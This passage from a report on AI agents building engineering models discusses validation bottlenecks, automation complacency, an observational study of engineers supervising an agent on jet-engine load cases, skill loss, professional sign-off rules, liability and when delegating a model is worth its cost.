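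People can still give such choices away. Many of the Atria Dawn researchers let their agents act without asking permission so that long runs would not stall. The developers say that the limits on the agents' authority came from convenience rather than a deliberate decision. A council could likewise give away the choice of how much protection its flood wall provides if it approved a design without noticing that the agent had made that choice.

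### Validation as the bottleneck

Google DeepMind argues that agents make ideas and candidate solutions easy to produce, but testing them in the real world stays slow and expensive, so validation limits the pace of science. Mathematics is largely an exception, because a computer can check a formal proof. In biology, cells still need time to grow, even in an automated laboratory.

How much time agents save engineers depends on how much of a project is modelling. Suppose the study for the flood wall takes eight weeks of modelling and four weeks of surveying and drilling, one after the other. If agents do the modelling in a day, the study takes just over four weeks instead of twelve. Even if the modelling took no time, the study would be only three times as fast.

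Better agents could shorten the fieldwork too, by working out which measurements would change the design. If the wall would be the same whether the clay were three or five metres deep, nobody needs to drill to find out the depth. A validated simulation can also rule out poor designs before anybody tests them.

The bottleneck also affects less of the work than the argument implies, because much of the checking in engineering is verification, which needs no new measurements. Code can test the time step or the water balance for a thousand designs overnight, but it cannot test whether the model is right about a hundred-year flood that the gauge has never recorded. More gauges would provide more data from each flood, but the town would still have to wait for floods to happen.

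## Whether engineers catch agents' mistakes and keep the skill to do so

An engineer who keeps the final decision still has to notice the agent's mistakes. Automated checks catch some faults, but people can only write checks for faults they have thought of. Pilots and chemical plant operators had the same problem long before language models.

### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where a control system does the routine work and a human operator watches it. The designer automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves the operator to notice faults, work out their causes and take over. These are the hardest parts of the job, and the operator now gets less practice for them. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Experienced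 operators may lose this skill after a long time of only watching. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because the plant is then behaving abnormally.

Watching is also difficult. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a fault for as long as it can compensate for it. Calibration similarly hid the missing correction in the electrode model.

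Part of Bainbridge's argument depends on speed and applies less to engineering models. A plant operator may have minutes to act, but an engineer can take an afternoon to examine a flood model. But her point about knowledge applies fully. She argues that people remember what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

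Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies, for example by accepting a result without a check that would have exposed an error. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026), a synthesis of research on engineering education, contrasts it with under-reliance, where people make too little use of a system that works. Checking can also add to the operators' work and make performance worse. In one experiment that Bainbridge cites, a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

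Less careful checking doesn't always mean more errors. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its models wrong and engineers miss a fifth of the faulty ones, so 2% of all models go out with an error. A better agent gets only 1% wrong. The engineers grow careless and miss three fifths of the faulty models, but only 0.6% of all models now go out with an error. The risk is greater when somebody gives the better agent an unfamiliar kind of job and it gets 10% wrong again. If the engineers still miss three fifths of the faulty models, 6% of all models go out with an error, three times the original rate.

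### Two engineers and one jet engine part

In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) observed two engineers supervising an agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) at GKN Aerospace, a Swedish manufacturer of jet engine components. The engineers had to turn a file of 100 new load cases from the engine's manufacturer into input files for a finite element program. The load cases were for a turbine rear structure, which passes forces between adjacent parts at the back of the engine. A company document called a design practice prescribes the steps for this conversion.

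The delivery differed from the previous one in four ways. The file had a new format, and two attachment points had new names. Either change would eventually have stopped a program. The other two differences would have produced wrong stresses without an error message. The forces were in thousands of pounds instead of newtons, and all forces in one direction (*Fx*) had to be multiplied by 1.04 because of a mistake in the manufacturer's export. Only the printed task description given to each engineer mentioned this correction.

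| | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with agents | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
| Reading before the start | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Way of working | Asked for a plan, approved it, let the agent do the rest | Asked for one step at a time and ran the scripts himself |
| Who brought up the factor of 1.04 | The agent, in its plan | The engineer, at the very end |
| Checking at the end | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
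| Final result | Correct | Correct |

Engineer 2 nearly delivered the wrong forces. When he thought he had finished, he asked the agent to compare the work with the design practice, after a researcher reminded him that it could. The agent found and fixed three faults, including a bearing that should not have been in the output. He then asked for a final check, and the agent replied that all the steps were covered. He remembered the factor of 1.04 only after that reply.

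The agent's answer was correct as far as it went, since the factor was part of the task description, not the design practice. But an engineer could easily have taken it to mean the job was done. Without the correction, every *Fx* force would have been almost 4% too low. The output didn't reveal the error either, because the program selected six critical load cases and warned that the new loads exceeded the old ones both before and after the correction.

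This near miss is the most useful observation in the study, and it appears only in the supplement. It shows how a check that both the person and the agent consider complete can miss an omission, but not how often this happens. If engineers delivered the wrong forces in three quarters of such sessions, two sessions in a row would still produce correct forces about one time in 16.

The study also provides little evidence on whether engineers catch an agent's mistakes, because the agent hardly made any. Engineer 1 reviewed a correct script, so the study doesn't show whether he would have noticed a wrong one. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues ran the agent ten more times without an engineer, and it passed every time. At 95% confidence, this means its true success rate is at least 74%. They calculate that showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 passes in a row.

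Conditions were also favourable, because the engineers worked on a single task with a researcher in the room, and the correction had its own heading on the sheet in front of them. In an ordinary project, the correction might be in an email from last month. Pradas-Gómez works for GKN. He and his colleagues describe the experiment as illustrative and call for a controlled study in which more engineers do the same kind of work with and without an agent.

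### Evidence from programming and medicine

Programmers have worked with agents for longer, and their own impressions have proved unreliable. Alenezi cites a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's agents are much better, so the slowdown may be gone, but the misjudgement suggests that engineers who say they check an agent's work thoroughly could be wrong about that too.

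*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects further observations of this kind. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. When an agent keeps asking for permission, users stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

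In modelling, the equivalent of passing the tests is a converged solver run or a good fit, and earlier examples showed that either proves little. The habit of trusting tests could do more damage in engineering than in programming, because a programmer can run the program and see whether it does what the user wanted, while an engineer can't check a model's predictions against a flood that won't happen until next century.

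*The Skill Atrophy Trap* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a 2025 Microsoft Research survey of 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The correlation with confidence in AI could mean that such confidence makes people careless, or that people use AI confidently for tasks that need little thought.

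A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, reported by Scientific American, suggests that even highly skilled clinicians may get worse at parts of their job as they come to depend on AI. The researchers think that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they decide without it. One of them, Yuichi Mori, says that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Clinicians often repeat the same examination many times a week, whereas an engineer may build only a few models a year, so an engineering firm would have fewer results to judge from and would take longer to notice a loss of skill.

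None of these results shows what share of agents' errors engineers catch. Measuring that share requires deliveries in which somebody already knows where the errors are. If engineers normally caught 60% of the errors and an aid raised this to 80%, a trial would need about 80 reviews with the aid and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large engineering company could run such a trial within a year.

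### Aids for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing agents' work reduces the attention and skill that reviewing requires. They propose many remedies, which are reasonable candidates but still need testing on engineers, because the paper contains no experiment and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

They recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's. On the turbine part, Engineer 2 could have listed all the corrections he expected and compared the list with the finished script. He could also have recalculated one force by hand and checked it against the output file. A force of 10,000 pounds is 44.5 kilonewtons, or 46.3 after the correction. This check takes a minute and also catches wrong units. But someone who has forgotten the correction factor will also leave it out of the hand calculation, so a second engineer who starts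 from the manufacturer's original message is a better check than the first engineer calculating twice.

A firm can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting known faults in some of an agent's deliveries, counting how many the reviewers find, and removing the rest before anyone uses the model. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That objection is weaker if the firm announces the practice and says afterwards which faults it planted. A harder problem is that people plant only the faults they can think of, a weakness shared by the design rules for the ammonia plant.

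Firms could also track review times and approval rates. If reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have improved. Firms can find out which by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to rate their staff.

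Attaching evidence to each claim helps if the reviewer can check it quickly. For example, the agent could cite the line in the task description that requires the factor of 1.04. A long explanation of the agent's reasoning may do harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased misplaced trust and people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Whether engineers catch mistakes also depends on how the work is divided. Mitchell and colleagues prefer that the agent finish a logical unit of work for the person to review as a whole, rather than ask for approval of every action. The two sessions at GKN fit this advice. Engineer 1 saw all the unusual features of the delivery together in one plan, while Engineer 2 approved small steps and lost track of the one correction that was not part of any step. But small mistakes can spread quickly when agents act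 across several systems, as *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. An engineer should therefore see the plan before the agent starts a long series of dependent calculations.

Putting a named person in charge only helps if that person can do the job. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to have the necessary expertise, enough time and no personal benefit from approving the result. A project manager with a close deadline benefits from approving it, and a junior engineer who has never built such a model lacks the expertise to review it.

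### How junior engineers learn to see mistakes

Reviewers get much of the expertise they need from routine work. A contributor to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, gives the example of history matching, which means calibrating an oil reservoir model against past production. The contributor finds such work repetitive but says it teaches young engineers to spot problems and missing or spurious data, and to make judgements when data are scarce.

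Someone who has calibrated a few flood models by hand knows which parameters control how fast a flood recedes. The agents that calibrated the CREST model often adjusted the wrong ones. An engineer who has only approved calibrations may accept this mistake, because adjusting the wrong parameters can still improve the fit.

In an apprenticeship, beginners do simple work for experts and learn from them in return. The economist Luis Rayo warns in Kellogg Insight (2026) that AI could destroy this system by doing the apprentices' tasks more efficiently. The researcher Matt Beane, quoted in Communications of the ACM, says that senior engineers work faster and better with AI, but that the same systems can harm younger workers who would otherwise learn by working with experts.

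Studies of students show that AI's effect on learning depends on how they use it. Alenezi describes research in which novices with code generators finished their tasks faster, and not all of them learned less. Some used the generated code to understand the problem, while others came to depend on it and did worse later without help. Weaker students often overestimated how well they had performed. In a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two thirds of the studies reported that over-reliance led to superficial learning. This is a share of studies, not students, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

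These results probably also apply to engineers in training, but the illusion of competence could last much longer for them. A programming student gets an error message within seconds, whereas a young hydrologist may wait years for a flood that tests the model.

Not all routine work is worth preserving. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect agents to take over dexterity, such as knowing a program's commands and file formats, and want engineers to keep judgement, such as knowing whether a result makes physical sense. They cite Engineer 2, who came to understand the task step by step while the agent wrote the code, as evidence that engineers can learn while supervising an agent. But nobody tested what he had learned, and he already worked as an engineer.

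The distinction between dexterity and judgement is also less clear in practice. Converting a rain gauge's file from inches to millimetres takes dexterity, but an engineer who does it by hand may notice that the gauge recorded nothing during the largest storm, which takes judgement.

### Practice without the agent and against it

In *AI Efficiency Could Cost Us the Next Generation of Experts* (IEEE Spectrum, September 2026), an engineer explains why his team kept manual steps in the digital control system of a US nuclear plant. According to a summary by AInauten News (2026), he argues that operators who only supervise gradually lose their mental model of the plant, and that automation tends to hand back control just when it is in trouble. Keeping the manual steps puts Bainbridge's argument into practice. She had suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift,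 or practise on a simulator if that was impossible.

Mitchell and colleagues also want experts to regularly do the underlying task without AI. A hydrology office could have its engineers calibrate one flood model in ten by hand and compare the result with the agent's. This takes time, but it also gives the client an independent check.

Other proposals train engineers by having them challenge an agent's work. Alenezi recommends a teaching loop in which students delegate a task to an agent and then verify the result. Delegating also takes skill. In a study of students' failed instructions to a code generator, replacing informal words with the correct technical terms hardly helped. Instructions worked when they contained enough information, such as the inputs, outputs and special cases. Engineering students must also give an agent enough information, such as which loads act on a bracket.

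Teachers could use faulty models with known errors to teach verification. The motor model that created energy would make a good exercise, because its curves match the measurements. Exercises like this give the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential for learning. But she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. For models, these strategies would include checking conservation laws, units and extreme cases.

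LeadDev's *Junior engineers are skipping straight to architect-level thinking* (2026) proposes that beginners use AI first as a tutor, then as a copilot, and finally to speed up work they understand. Scott Hanselman, interviewed in InfoQ's *How Will We Train Developers If AI Does the Routine Work*, suggests a system like the one in nursing, where an experienced professional supervises a newcomer on real work. Both ideas come from software development, and neither source reports a trial. Both also require senior staff to have time to teach, which a firm may not give them if it bought agents to save that time.

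### What happened with earlier engineering software

A common reply is that engineers have heard warnings about lost skill before. Finite element software took over most of the arithmetic of stress analysis, and few engineers would now solve such a problem by hand. Losing that skill did limited harm because the solver does the arithmetic reliably and gives the same answer every time. Engineers still chose the loads, supports and mesh, and kept simple hand calculations as a check.

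However, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues cite a warning from the aerospace community that heavy reliance on software can leave engineers with a superficial understanding of the physics. They also report that engineers treat even rule-based design programs as black boxes because the rules, though all written down, form chains too long to follow. In the past, tools that shortened development led to more complex products that took about as long to develop. If agents have the same effect, engineers will spend the saved hours on more elaborate models and have no more time for checking or practice than before.

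Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. This second point is weaker, because agents are also making fewer mistakes, and a user who has learned to check units and conservation laws can use the same checks on newer agents.

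The comparison with finite element software fails mainly because agents take over more of the engineer's work. Engineers using a solver still chose the loads and supports themselves, so they practised that skill on every job. In the bracket project, agents made those choices too, and guessed the load of 200 newtons from a photograph. An engineer who has never had to choose a load may not think to ask where that number came from.

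## Who signs off and who is liable

Whoever signs off on an engineering model is responsible for every load and dimension in it, including those an agent chose. The rules on who may sign differ by country and, within a country, by industry.

### Who may seal a document

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, usually after a degree, several years of experience and two exams. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the 69 licensing boards, provides the exams and writes a model law that states can adopt. Licensed engineers put a seal on drawings and reports. According to a definition in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), the seal represents that the engineer is "in responsible control of the sealed document". The model rules it quotes also require a digital signature to be under the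 sole control of the person using it, so giving an agent the ability to apply the signature by itself would violate them.

The model law counts the design of products and machines as engineering if it may affect public safety. But most states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them. An engineer at a company that makes shelves could therefore approve a bracket the agents designed without a licence, while a town that hires a firm to design a flood wall needs a licensed engineer. For manufactured products, the law relies more on the company's liability for defects and on agencies that approve particular products, such as aircraft.

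Canada's provinces and territories define engineering in their own laws, and regulators enforce those definitions. Firms usually also need a permit. United Kingdom law mostly protects engineering titles rather than reserving the work for people who hold them. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, the Engineering Council keeps the register of Chartered Engineers, but people who aren't on it can legally design most structures. Large reservoirs are an exception, because the Reservoirs Act 1975 requires engineers from government-appointed panels. A British town might need a panel engineer for a flood storage reservoir upstream but not for a wall along the river.

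### Whether reviewing a finished report is enough

An American engineer may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge", which the NCEES model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets this strictly in *Responsible Charge*, which requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion. Reviewing finished documents "without involvement in the design and development process" is not enough.

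Under NSPE's definition, an engineer who hands a task to an agent and reads the finished report is not in responsible charge, however carefully they read it. Wilke, however, defines autonomous modelling as a complete workflow without human intervention at intermediate steps, followed by a professional's sign-off. An engineer who modelled the bracket this way could not seal the result under NSPE's definition. The floating-wind system lets experts inspect and adjust the design between phases, but does not require them to. An engineer who used every such opportunity would have a much better claim to responsible charge than one who only submitted the final design.

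NSPE is a professional society, so its definition is not law, but some states have similar rules. In North Carolina, the engineer must have and use the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, not only at the end. The state's licensing board applies this rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which add that the engineer must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

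It is unclear how much the engineer must be able to do without the agent. If the output is a predicted flood level, the engineer can rerun the delivered model in minutes. If the output is the model itself, the engineer would have to be able to build one alone, and nobody could repeat a search through 500 programs by hand. The guidelines also require the engineer to fully understand the results, so rerunning the model is probably not enough.

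In the NSPE ethics case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an engineer used AI to draft a groundwater report and to produce plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles, and NSPE's ethics board found that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control. The board did object that the engineer had uploaded the client's data without permission and left out citations. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had not maintained responsible charge over the plans.

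The case leaves open whether a thorough check of an agent's design is enough if it happens only after the design is finished. NSPE's definition rules this out, but the board's reasoning about the report suggests it could be enough. The board compares AI to an engineering intern and says the engineer should set the constraints, question the proposals, and understand the result before accepting it. For the flood wall, the engineer could safely meet this standard by writing the specification, approving the agent's plan, and examining the calibration before the agent uses the model to size the wall.

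Sealing unchecked work was dangerous long before AI. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same continuous rods, so the connection at the upper walkway carried only that walkway's weight. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each rod with two, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the connection. The engineering firm put its review stamp on the drawings without calculating the new load. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers, and in 1988 an appeals court rejected their argument that the connection had been the fabricator's responsibility. A similar argument blaming an AI agent would probably fail too.

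### What professional bodies have said about AI

Professional bodies agree that responsibility stays with people. In the United States, the American Society of Civil Engineers published *Policy Statement 573* (2024), and NCEES adopted a position at its August 2025 meeting, as reported in its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). In Canada, Engineers Canada published *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* (2026), Alberta's regulator, APEGA, published *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), and Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, published *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). In Europe, Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers published *Calculation models*, and Engineers Europe, a federation of national associations, published *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*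 (2026).

| Body | Date | Central wording |
|---|---|---|
| ASCE | July 2024 | "AI cannot be held accountable" |
| Institution of Structural Engineers | June 2025 | Language models "cannot currently be relied upon as independent checkers" |
| APEGA | July 2025 | Engineers who cannot judge AI results "should not use AI tools in their practice" |
| NCEES | August 2025 | "Licensed professionals retain ultimate responsibility for decisions" |
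| Engineers Canada | March 2026 | The challenge is to establish that "human accountability remains foundational" |
| PEGNL | May 2026 | Substantive practice "will remain fully that of the Professional Engineers and Geoscientists" |
| Engineers Europe | July 2026 | Responsibility "is personal and cannot be delegated to tools or systems" |

Professional bodies differ in what they expect of engineers, including whether to tell clients about the use of AI. NSPE's ethics board found no duty to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it, though the board recommends considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* tells engineers always to be upfront with clients about using AI. McArdle and Benz (2025) report in *AI Readiness Across the Professions and What it Means for Insurers* that a binding standard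 from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors requires British surveyors to disclose AI use from 9 March 2026.

The Institution of Structural Engineers also has the most specific rule about checking. For the two highest categories of check in the UK's road and bridge standards, it says the checker should not use the same language model as the designer, or any tool built on that model. Two products with different names may run on the same model and miss the same errors. The agents that reviewed the ammonia plant ran on the same language model as the agents that designed it, so they would not have met this condition.

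Engineers Europe recommends matching the checks to the risk. Basic review is enough when AI tidies up the text of a flood report, but a competent engineer should review a preliminary analysis that uses AI. If AI influences the height of a flood wall, the work needs formal verification and validation, traceable data and assumptions, and independent review. North Carolina's guidelines require direct control in every project that uses AI, whatever the risk.

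Engineers Canada thinks non-humans may eventually practise engineering, whereas ASCE and NCEES describe AI only as a tool.

Few of these positions are binding in themselves. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the NCEES position to the state's engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. In the UK, the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026), updated in February, has a new principle about responsibility for technology, including AI, but describes its contents as "not rules". A regulator can still discipline an engineer for careless use of AI under its ordinary rules on competence and supervision.

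### How regulators judge a model's credibility

An engineer's signature is weak evidence of a model's quality, so some agencies also ask for evidence about the model itself. NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers had used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of insulating foam hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the program. Under the standard, engineers grade a model from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the robustness of the results. A decision-maker can then see, for example, that a model has excellent verification but has never been tested realistically. The first edition also graded the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model. An agent has no such qualifications,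 so a team would have to rely on the supervising engineer's qualifications or on tests of the agent.

In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance, building on ASME's standard V&V 40, on models that manufacturers submit as evidence for medical devices. The amount of evidence needed to support a model depends on its risk, which combines how much the decision relies on the model with how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not models that only learn patterns from data. Because coverage depends on the kind of model, a physical model written by an agent would be included.

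The magnesium stent that GPT-6 Astra improved is a medical device, so it makes a good example. Suppose an agent had also built the model that predicts the strain, and the manufacturer wanted to use it to show that the struts will not crack when the balloon expands. If the manufacturer will also expand hundreds of real stents, the model has little influence on the decision. If the model replaces most of those tests, its influence is high, and a cracked stent could seriously harm a patient. The manufacturer would then need strong evidence on points such as these:

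| What V&V 40 considers | Evidence for the stent model |
|---|---|
| Software and code | The solver version gives correct answers to problems with known solutions |
| Numerical error | A finer mesh barely changes the strain in the bends |
| Use error | A second person compares the agent's inputs with the drawings and material tests |
| Model form and inputs | Other plausible material laws, friction values and strut thicknesses lead to the same verdict |
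| Comparison with tests | Real stents, expanded with the same balloon, open as predicted within a limit set beforehand |
| Relevance to the question | The tests include the redesigned bends and show whether they crack |

An agent could produce much of the numerical evidence overnight, but it could not supply the physical tests. Those tests also have to measure the right quantities. A laboratory can easily measure the stent's diameter during expansion, but a model may predict the diameter well and still get the strain in a tiny bend wrong. The 14% improvement that one of the agent's designs showed in a more detailed simulation would not count as validation, because it compares one model with another. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* that good predictions alone don't justify using a model in engineering.

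The EU AI Act affects few models of this kind. Its duties for high-risk systems cover AI used as a safety component in regulated products or in infrastructure such as the water supply. They probably don't cover an agent that helps write an ordinary flood model, but they could cover an AI system that controls a waterworks' safety valves. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

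### Who pays when a checked model fails

Suppose an engineer checks and seals the agent's design for the flood wall, and a few years later a moderate flood comes over the top. The model was set up with the railway culvert clear, but gravel had half filled it.

The town would probably claim against the engineering firm first. In most legal systems, the town would have to show that the firm was negligent, meaning it took less care than a competent engineer would have. Nobody inspected the culvert, so this claim looks strong. If the wall had failed in a thousand-year flood it was never meant to hold back, the firm would probably owe nothing. The individual engineer may also be liable in some places, and the licensing board can take action even if nobody claims damages. By contrast, a US manufacturer can be liable for a defective bracket even if it took all reasonable care.

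Professional guidance can influence what a court regards as competent care. The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) explicitly says that its AI guidelines do not establish any part of that standard and are suggestions that firms may take into account. A claimant's lawyer could still ask why a firm ignored them. The standard could also rise as agents improve. Once they can easily test a hundred blocked-culvert scenarios, a firm that tested none may look careless.

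Software vendors are harder to hold liable. Their licences typically make users responsible for checking the results and limit damages, often to about the price of the software. OpenFOAM is free and comes with no warranty. The software is often not at fault. In 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank off Norway, partly because analysts had used a poor mesh in a solver that worked correctly, and so underestimated the shear stress in some walls by 47%.

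A new EU directive lets people who suffer injury or damage to private property claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence. A resident with a flooded house might benefit, but the town could not use the directive to recover the cost of its wall. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

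The firm's professional indemnity insurance normally pays for negligent mistakes, up to a limit, but exclusions for AI already exist. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, released generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 that also applies to errors-and-omissions policies, which protect professionals. These exclusions don't mean that most engineers have lost their cover, but a firm that uses agents needs to check its policy.

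The firm also needs to read its next policy. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the work was done earlier. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2029, a claim made that year about a model from 2026 may not be covered. The records that North Carolina requires, including data inputs and validation procedures, could help the firm show what the agent did and what the engineer checked.

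The best-known court decisions on unchecked AI work concern lawyers, not engineers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court cases invented by ChatGPT. The judge accepted the use of AI but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. No ruling on an engineering model built by an agent is as well known. A case may have escaped notice, because construction disputes often settle privately.

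### Signing for the result or certifying the tool

Wilke, like Yu and colleagues, wants a human engineer to remain accountable for the result. Yu and colleagues argue that the engineer who submits a design should keep ultimate accountability, with the AI system as a "computational collaborator rather than a legal author". They also want applicants to disclose the AI's role, and to withdraw if a certificate would conceal it. Keeping an engineer accountable clearly benefits the client, who knows whom to question or sue over the result.

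A signature can assign blame without making the design any safer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. Engineers can miss an agent's mistakes even when they look for them, and they may look less carefully under a deadline.

Liability may give the firm too little incentive to do a thorough review. Suppose a failure of the wall would cause $10 million in damage, and a thorough review would reduce its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. On average, the review prevents $8,000 of damage, so it is well worth its $3,000 cost. But if the contract limits the firm's liability to $1 million, the firm saves only $800 on average, and even less if its insurer pays. The town should therefore specify and pay for the review instead of relying on the threat of a lawsuit.

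Another proposal, from NSPE, is that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. The 2023 version of this position did not mention people who deploy such systems. The new wording could include an engineer who only sets up an agent for the flood wall. In comments to the US government, NSPE has also recommended that a third party verify AI systems, with a professional engineer in responsible charge.

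Aviation already certifies some tools. If a program replaces a check on aircraft software and nobody verifies its output, the developer has to qualify the program first. This works best for a tool with a narrow task and a fixed version, but an agent does a wide range of tasks, and a new language model can change its behaviour. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 jobs would also take about 3,000 faultless test jobs, and the result would not carry over to a different kind of job.

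A firm can instead have its process certified. The Institution of Structural Engineers suggests that larger organisations may want certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Certification can show that a firm trains its staff and records its risks, but not that a particular wall is high enough.

It would be more practical to certify the ordinary code that checks the agent's work, such as a test of the water balance or of the stress limits. Such code can stay the same when the language model changes, and engineers can test it with planted faults. Under FEMA's rules for flood maps, the agency already accepts the program, and an engineer certifies the analysis made with it. An agent-built model could be handled the same way, with certified checks for the water balance and a signature from an engineer who has examined the culvert.

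## What cheaper modelling does to engineers' jobs

Engineers do much more on a project than modelling. If modelling takes 40% of a project's hours and agents make it ten times faster, it shrinks to 4% of the original hours. The other 60% stay as they were, so the project still needs 64% of the hours. In general,

remaining share of hours = 1 − *p* + *p*/*s*,

where *p* is the share of hours that goes into modelling and *s* is how many times faster modelling becomes. Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law.

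| Share of hours spent on modelling | Modelling twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 28% | 20% |

Once modelling is ten times faster, further speed saves little time. In the project where modelling took 40% of the hours, making it instantaneous would save only another 4% of the original total. Time spent checking the agent's work matters more, and the formula leaves it out. If checking takes 10% of the original hours, the project needs 74% of those hours instead of 64%.

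The rest of the work, such as drilling, may speed up much less. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### When it pays to delegate a model

Agents are cheap, with costs per job from about a dollar to a few hundred dollars in the earlier examples, but that alone doesn't make delegation worthwhile. A client should delegate a model if

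*A* + *R*ₐ + *P*ₐ*L* < *H* + *R*ₕ + *P*ₕ*L*.

Here *A* is the cost of the agent and *H* is the cost of a human modeller. *R* is the cost of reviewing each one's work, *P* is the probability that an error gets past the review, and *L* is the damage such an error does.

Take two jobs for the town with the river. The first is a screening study that ranks twelve possible routes for the flood wall. Engineers will analyse the best routes again anyway, so a mistake wastes a few days of work. The second is the model that sets the height of the wall. An engineer's hour costs $150, and all the numbers are invented:

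| | Screening, engineer | Screening, agent | Wall height, engineer | Wall height, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | $2,400 | $20 | $30,000 | $500 |
| Review | $150 | $300 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Probability of a missed error | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Damage from a missed error | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss | $100 | $500 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $2,650 | $820 | $46,000 | $62,500 |

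In both jobs, the agent's work is five times as likely to contain a missed error. The town should still delegate the screening study, where an error costs little, but it should not delegate the wall height on these terms. That would hold even if the agent were free, because the total cost would fall only to $62,000.

Spending another $20,000 on review would bring the agent's total cost to $42,500, less than the engineer's, if it cut the probability of a missed error to 0.1%. Without the extra review, delegation is cheaper only if that probability is below about 1 in 300. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 900 deliveries without a missed error, so for safety-critical work the town would have to rely on judgement to estimate the probability, which is the most important number in the condition.

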